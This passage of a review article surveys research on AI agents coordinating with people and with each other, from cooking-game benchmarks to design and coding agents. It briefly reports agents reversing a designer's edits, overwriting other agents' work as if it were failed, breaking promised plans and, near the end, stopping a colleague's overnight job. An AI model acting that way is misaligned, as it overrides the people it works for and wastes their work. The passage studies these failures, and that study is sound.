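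In a preliminary experiment, the researchers added 0.3 times the number of constructive interdependences to the training reward. The agents learned to cooperate more and scored about as well as before. Sheng and Paleja had found that rewarding every handover sharply reduced the score, so it may matter that the new reward excludes useless exchanges. Nobody has reported how well people work with the retrained agents.

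### The same score with different roles

Roles can also change while the score stays the same. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) present software for running game experiments in a web browser and demonstrate it with two small studies in Cramped Room. In one, 23 people each played 20 games with the same self-play agent, and in the other, 18 pairs of people played 20 games together. These numbers exclude participants who were almost entirely inactive or left the page for most of a game.

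Pairs of people improved steadily, but the scores of people playing with the agent did not change significantly. Over the 20 games, though, people playing with the agent made a growing share of the deliveries. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the score barely reflected what people were learning because the agent could do most of the task alone. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per game, substantially more than a person and the agent together.

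This may be redirection, but the study cannot establish that. People may have liked delivering soup, or the agent may have kept getting to the onions first and left them little else to do. The number of deliveries also measures only the last step. Someone who delivers four of six soups but adds only two of the 18 onions has done less than two-thirds of the work. McDonald and Gonzalez recruited the two groups separately and present the studies as a proof of concept.

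### Tests for awkward situations

An average score can also hide rare failures. If an assistant gets badly stuck in one game in 1,000, a 300-game study has only a 26% chance of including such a failure, but the assistant would get stuck about 1,000 times if people used it for a million games.

Knott and colleagues therefore borrowed *unit testing* from software engineering, where programmers write down unusual inputs and check that the program handles each one correctly. The researchers put a cooking agent in a situation where the right response is obvious, then check whether it responds that way within a time limit. They repeat each test 50 times, and vary details such as where the players stand. The situations include:

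| Situation | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| **The partner is blocking a dispenser** | Take the object it needs from a counter instead |
| **The agent is in the partner's path** | Move out of the way |
| **Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it** | Put its own object down |
| **There are unusually many objects on the counters** | Keep cooking |
| **The partner has stopped moving** | Take over the partner's jobs |

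None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. The researchers also tested two models of human players, a cloned model and a hand-written planner with settings fitted to human games. These gave the clearest example of a difference that average scores can hide. With a varied set of partners, their averages were similar, at 71.8 for the cloned model and 77.7 for the planner. But in tests with unusual kitchen situations, the cloned model passed 21% and the planner 81%.

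An assistant that passes every test could still be unsafe to work beside, because the designers may not have thought of the situation that causes trouble. They also left out situations where several responses would be reasonable, which are common in real kitchens. The right response can also depend on the person. Taking over from a partner who has left the game is helpful, but a cook who has only paused to read the recipe might not want the assistant to finish the soup.

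### Can a human proxy replace a person?

Tests with people are slow and noisy, so researchers often replace the people with simulated players, called human proxies. These can be poor substitutes even in a single game. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that cooks trained to imitate recorded human play spend most of their time standing in one place, and suggests that the recorded games may have run too fast for people to react. A test with such a proxy may favour an agent that does everything itself. Liang and colleagues warn that an agent trained with a human model can exploit a similar proxy in the test, so they judged those agents only with real people.

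Above all, an ordinary cloned proxy does not learn from one game to the next. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) uses simulated people partly because real users would adapt, making it harder to isolate the effect of the training method. But adaptation can change which assistant looks best. Suppose a rigid assistant scores 60 points with people at first and 90 once they have learned to keep out of its way, while a flexible one scores 75 throughout. In tests with a proxy, the flexible assistant would always score higher. After ten games with people, the rigid one would score higher, but only because the people had adapted to it.

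*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared how people and artificial partners rank five kinds of agent, using *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On the ring, the human ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the proxy's ranking and 0.70 with the ranking from self-play partners. In Counter Circuit, the correlations were only 0.60 and 0.10.

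A random ranking of five agents would reach a correlation of 0.60 or more about 18% of the time. Self-play also came last in every ranking, which makes the agreement look better than it is. Without self-play, the correlations in Counter Circuit fall to 0.20 for the proxy and −0.80 for the self-play partners.

Biswas and colleagues tested the other four kinds of agent in the same kitchen, using human models from *ZSC-Eval* in place of people. The table lists both studies' rankings by score.

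| Agent in Counter Circuit | *ZSC-Eval*: people | *ZSC-Eval*: proxy | Biswas and colleagues: people | Biswas and colleagues: proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden-utility self-play** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Fictitious co-play** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3= |
| **MEP** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **COLE** | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3= |

In Biswas and colleagues' study, hidden-utility self-play fell from first with the proxy to third with people, while COLE rose from joint last to first. But the rankings from the two groups of people also differed, with a rank correlation of −0.80. The studies may have used differently trained versions of the agents, and their participants may have differed in skill. So a single small study with people does not give a reliable ranking either.

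Wang and colleagues propose testing with artificial partners whose preferences differ enough to require different responses. They divide the agent's score with each partner by the score of an agent trained for that partner. If an assistant scores 60 with a slow cook and the specialist scores 80, the result is 0.75, so the assistant isn't penalised for the cook's slowness. This method matched their human rankings better than the proxy did in Counter Circuit (1.00) and equally well on the ring (0.90). However, it inevitably disagrees with Biswas and colleagues' participants as much as the first group did.

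*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether rankings from artificial partners hold for people. It plans a study in which 100 people will play a different game alone and with each of four types of agent. The analysis will compare the agents relative to each participant's own baseline to reduce the effect of skill differences.

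### What to measure

A sound study would report at least five things:

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| **Score** | How much the pair got done | Who did the work, or whether the person wanted it done that way |
| **Collisions** | How often the players got in each other's way | Detours that people took to avoid a collision |
| **Human idle time** | How long the person had to wait | Whether they minded, or what they would rather have done |
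| **Who did what** | Whether roles changed and whether the players used each other's help | Whether the person chose their role |
| **Reported interference** | Whether the person felt the assistant got in their way | What caused it, or obstruction they did not notice |

These measures can support different conclusions, as they did in the gift-wrapping study. Kang and colleagues counted collisions per delivery, but a count per game is easier to interpret, especially with a record of whose move failed and who then gave way.

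Zhang and colleagues asked participants about interference right after each game, which let them judge the agent while they still remembered it. Having participants play several games in a row with the same agent, as in McDonald and Gonzalez's studies, would also show whether complaints fade because the agent adapts or because the person learns to work around it.

If there is a bystander, experimenters need to record that person's collisions, waiting time and complaints separately, because neither the score nor the user's ratings would reflect them.

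## Language-model agents as partners, 2023–2026

The cooking agents described so far learned about their partners from recorded or simulated games. A language model has also learned from recipes, traffic rules and much written advice on sharing work, so it can often predict what someone holding an empty plate will do next. Two agents built on such models may make compatible choices without practising together, because both start from the same common knowledge.

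The first language-model cooking agents, in 2023 and 2024, typically divided the job between two programs. The language model chose a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and a fast controller worked out the steps. The weakness of this design is delay. While the agent waits for the model's answer, it may be standing idle in the aisle. If the model needs two seconds to answer and the person moves three squares a second, the person may be six squares away and already holding the onion by the time the agent sets off.

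### Writing the player in advance

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) avoid this delay by having language models write a program that then plays the game without calling the model.

Each model works as a *coding agent*, with tools for editing files and running code. It gets the rules of the game and up to two hours, but no access to the internet or the game's source code. The researchers tell it to write a program that will work well with partners written independently. It never sees those partners, so it can test its program only with a copy or with partners it writes itself. Each model does this six times from scratch, with differently worded instructions, and the researchers then pair the finished programs with each other.

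One of the tests was the redesigned cooking game from *OvercookedV2*, in which one player may know the recipe while the other doesn't. The table shows the average scores, with "Best trained agent" being the highest cross-play score among six earlier methods, including other-play, fictitious co-play, MEP and GAMMA.

| Kitchen | Best trained agent: cross-play | GPT-6 Astra: self-play | GPT-6 Astra: cross-play | Claude Fable 5.1: cross-play |
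|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Button shows the recipe, simple** | 46 | 138 | 137 | 134 |
| **Button shows the recipe, ring** | 83 | 152 | 150 | 130 |
| **Players agree on signals, simple** | 7 | 161 | 155 | 172 |
| **Players agree on signals, wide** | 23 | 214 | 177 | 218 |
| **One player demonstrates, simple** | 112 | 198 | 191 | 196 |
| **One player demonstrates, wide** | 62 | 213 | 211 | 203 |

In most kitchens, Astra's programs scored almost as well with an unfamiliar partner as with a familiar one. Programs written by different models also worked together, and scored higher than the best trained agents did in cross-play. The improvement was largest where players had to agree on signals during the game.

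The comparison may be unfair to some of the trained agents. Two agents trained by fictitious co-play may each wait for the other to lead, as in the ring-shaped corridor, but either might do better with a person who leads.

Less capable models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged only 8 and 4 in cross-play in the two kitchens where players agree on signals. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* had found that programs written by older models coordinated poorly even in simple games. Part of the improvement comes from testing and revising the code, but Astra beat the best trained agents in nine of ten game settings even when it had to write the program in one go.

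The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models only for the highest self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. A capable model can therefore invent private conventions as readily as an agent trained by self-play, if the goal rewards them.

### How the programs coordinate

Chirra and colleagues also examined the code. Several programs contain devices that the earlier methods tried to produce through training:

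- **Right of way.** When two cooks block each other, one of Astra's programs compares what they are carrying. A finished dish has priority over a raw ingredient, which has priority over an empty plate. The cook with lower priority moves into a side bay. If the conflict lasts more than three steps, the program gives way whatever it is carrying.
- **Counting the partner's work.** The same program subtracts the ingredients in its partner's hands from the list of what it still has to fetch. It drops this assumption after 20 steps without seeing the partner, so a partner who wanders off doesn't hold up the soup.
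- **Learning a signal.** One of Fable's programs considers 17 explanations of what its partner's position and direction might mean, including that they mean nothing. It updates the probabilities as deliveries succeed or fail.
- **Changing a signal.** Another of Fable's programs marks the recipe by putting objects on counters. If the pot stays empty for 20 steps, or the cook starts the wrong soup, it tries a different arrangement.
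- **Offering another role.** If a cook has food ready but has never understood its partner's signals, it leaves an empty plate within the partner's reach. The partner knows the recipe and can fill the plate with the right soup.

Offering the plate only mildly redirects the partner, who can leave it alone until the program eventually takes it back. The right-of-way rule can still obstruct someone. A person with empty hands who meets a program carrying an onion has to move or wait a few steps, even if they were on their way to rescue a burning pan.

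Some models also created their own practice partners. In one run, Fable wrote partners that moved at half speed, to check that its program would wait long enough for a slow cook to respond to a signal. Strouse and colleagues had included beginners in training for a similar reason.

### Prior knowledge, and what it is worth

A model might have done well because its training data described these kitchens. To test this, Chirra and colleagues asked the models to name the six kitchens, describe their difficulties and draw their floor plans. Fable named all six, while Astra named none and scored zero on describing the difficulties. No model reproduced any floor plan exactly. Since Astra's programs did about as well as Fable's, memory of the published kitchens is unlikely to be the main explanation.

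The questions can't rule it out, because a model may use something it read without being able to recall it on request. Two kitchens the researchers designed themselves are a better check. Astra averaged 66 and 77 in cross-play there, while agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 31 and 36. When paired with themselves, the trained agents scored higher than Astra in the first kitchen (90 to 74) but not in the second (80 to 81).

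General knowledge is harder to separate from skill, and perhaps there is no need to, because people also rely on shared knowledge when they work with strangers. But the programs might share assumptions that people do not have, and no people took part in any of these tests. Chirra and colleagues caution against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

Their closest test to playing with people used the card game Hanabi. They gave Fable a written guide to conventions that human players use, then paired its programs with a bot that follows the same guide. The average score was 20.3 out of 25 with the guide and 14.9 without it, and none of the trained agents they tested exceeded 5.6. This is an advantage over learning from play, since a household could also write down how it likes to share the kitchen. But with bots trained on recorded human games, the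 guide lowered Fable's score from 19.3 to 18.2, probably because those players followed other conventions, so an assistant needs the conventions of the particular people it works with.

### Designers and an agent on one canvas

In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, first released in March, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a language-model agent that edits web page designs in Figma, a program that lets several people work on the same canvas. Users talk to the agent and watch it add and change elements one at a time.

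Ten professional designers tried the first version. Watching the agent work gave them ideas about where to help. But it tracked changes to the canvas without recording who had made them, so it sometimes misread or reversed a designer's edit. If a designer moved a button to the left, for example, the agent might treat the new position as a mistake and move the button back. Designers who ran into this stopped editing while the agent was working. Like the people who learned to stay out of the self-play agent's way in Cramped Room, they avoided conflict by doing less of what they wanted.

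The second version, CLEO, separates the user's edits from its own and gives priority to the user's. It changes its plan only if the user's edits conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. Twelve other designers used CLEO to complete a section of a portfolio and to create a start-up's web page. The next day, they watched recordings of their work and explained what they had done. The researchers analysed 255 turns, each covering the agent's work on one request. A turn could include several kinds of behaviour.

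| What the designer did | Share of turns | When they tended to do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Watched** | 70% | They did not know what the agent could do, or wanted to time their own work to fit |
| **Left the agent to it** | 69% | Their own work was more important |
| **Worked at the same time** | 34% | They had no other work, and showing was easier than explaining |
| **Gave a new instruction** | 27% | They had other work, and explaining was easier |
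| **Stopped the agent** | 7% | They thought it could not do the task, or did not know how to help |

Designers joined in for reasons besides correcting mistakes. Some did a job the agent had not reached yet, or copied part of its unfinished design to use elsewhere. Others saw something on the canvas that gave them a new idea. A more accurate agent would therefore remove only some of the reasons to intervene. If it worked too fast for anyone to follow, designers might also lose the chance to join in.

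The study gives a good account of why people change roles, but it does not show how well CLEO prevents conflicts. Different designers used the two versions, and Son and colleagues do not report how often each version reversed someone's edit.

### Two coding agents, one codebase

Studies of agents that share code with each other provide clearer numbers. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The agents worked in separate copies of the software and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features.

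Pairs based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of one agent that built both features alone. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

Messages between agents reduced overlapping edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts closely. In 42% of them, an agent received its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warns that adding a certain section will cause a conflict, and the other replies that it will add the complete section.

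Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (November 2026), Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on two kinds of task. In "contradictory" tasks, two developers want changes to the same code that clash unless someone combines them carefully. In "complementary" tasks, the two pieces of code have to fit together.

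| How Claude Opus 4.8 worked | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent with both requests** | 62% | 86% |
| **Two agents, unaware of each other** | 16% | 57% |
| **Two agents that can send messages** | 20% | 63% |
| **The same, and each sees the other's request** | 56% | 83% |
| **Two agents, one after the other** | 54% | 77% |

Most of the gap comes from missing information, since two agents that see both requests do nearly as well as a single agent. But letting agents message each other, which allowed them to ask for that information, helped very little. Having the agents work one after the other recovers most of the loss with about the same amount of computation, but the last of a hundred agents would have to wait for the other 99.

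Teams of agents sometimes do better than a single agent. In *AsynCodeBench*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) divided larger programming tasks among specialised agents and tried four ways of organising them. Six of ten models did better in their best team than alone. The other four did worse, including two that passed 93.6% of the tests alone. Choosing each model's best team after seeing the results makes teamwork look better than it would in practice.

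These results fit with the success of the cooking programs. Their designers knew that the programs would play with an unfamiliar partner and what both players wanted, and each program could see some of its partner's actions as they happened. Agents in separate copies of a codebase can't see each other's unfinished work and usually know only their own developer's request.

### From the kitchen to shared files

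An agent that plans as if it were alone gets in the way when editing shared files, just as it does in the kitchen. Settling early who does what also helps in both settings. In *CooperBench*, pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had conflicting edits 29% of the time, compared with 51% for other pairs.

Keeping out of each other's way is less useful in a codebase than in a kitchen, where two cooks can usually see whether the soup is coming along. Two agents can edit different lines and still produce code that does not work, for example because one piece returns a list and the other needs a table. In 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the changes merged without trouble but did not fit together. The conflict appears only when someone runs the combined program. *AECP* (2026) proposes checking each agent's code against a record of what it agreed to provide, which would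 reveal such mismatches sooner.

People can also copy files, so they don't have to take turns with an agent the way two cooks in a kitchen with one ladle do. A designer who wants to try something can duplicate the agent's unfinished page and work on the copy.

People can also undo an edit, but not a collision with a hot pan, so an assistant in a digital workspace can act on a weaker guess, provided that the user notices the change and can easily reverse it. But agents can undo edits too, and when Mediratta and colleagues let agents working in turn see the history of earlier edits, the share of hand-offs in which one overwrote the other's work rose from 15% to 30%. The agents often judged the earlier edits against their own request and replaced them as if they were failed attempts. Knowing who made a change helped CLEO because it gave the user's edits priority, a rule the coding agents didn't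 have.

Some digital actions also have irreversible effects. If an agent stops a colleague's overnight job, as some did in *Worse Together*, the colleague can rerun it later but has lost that night's running time.
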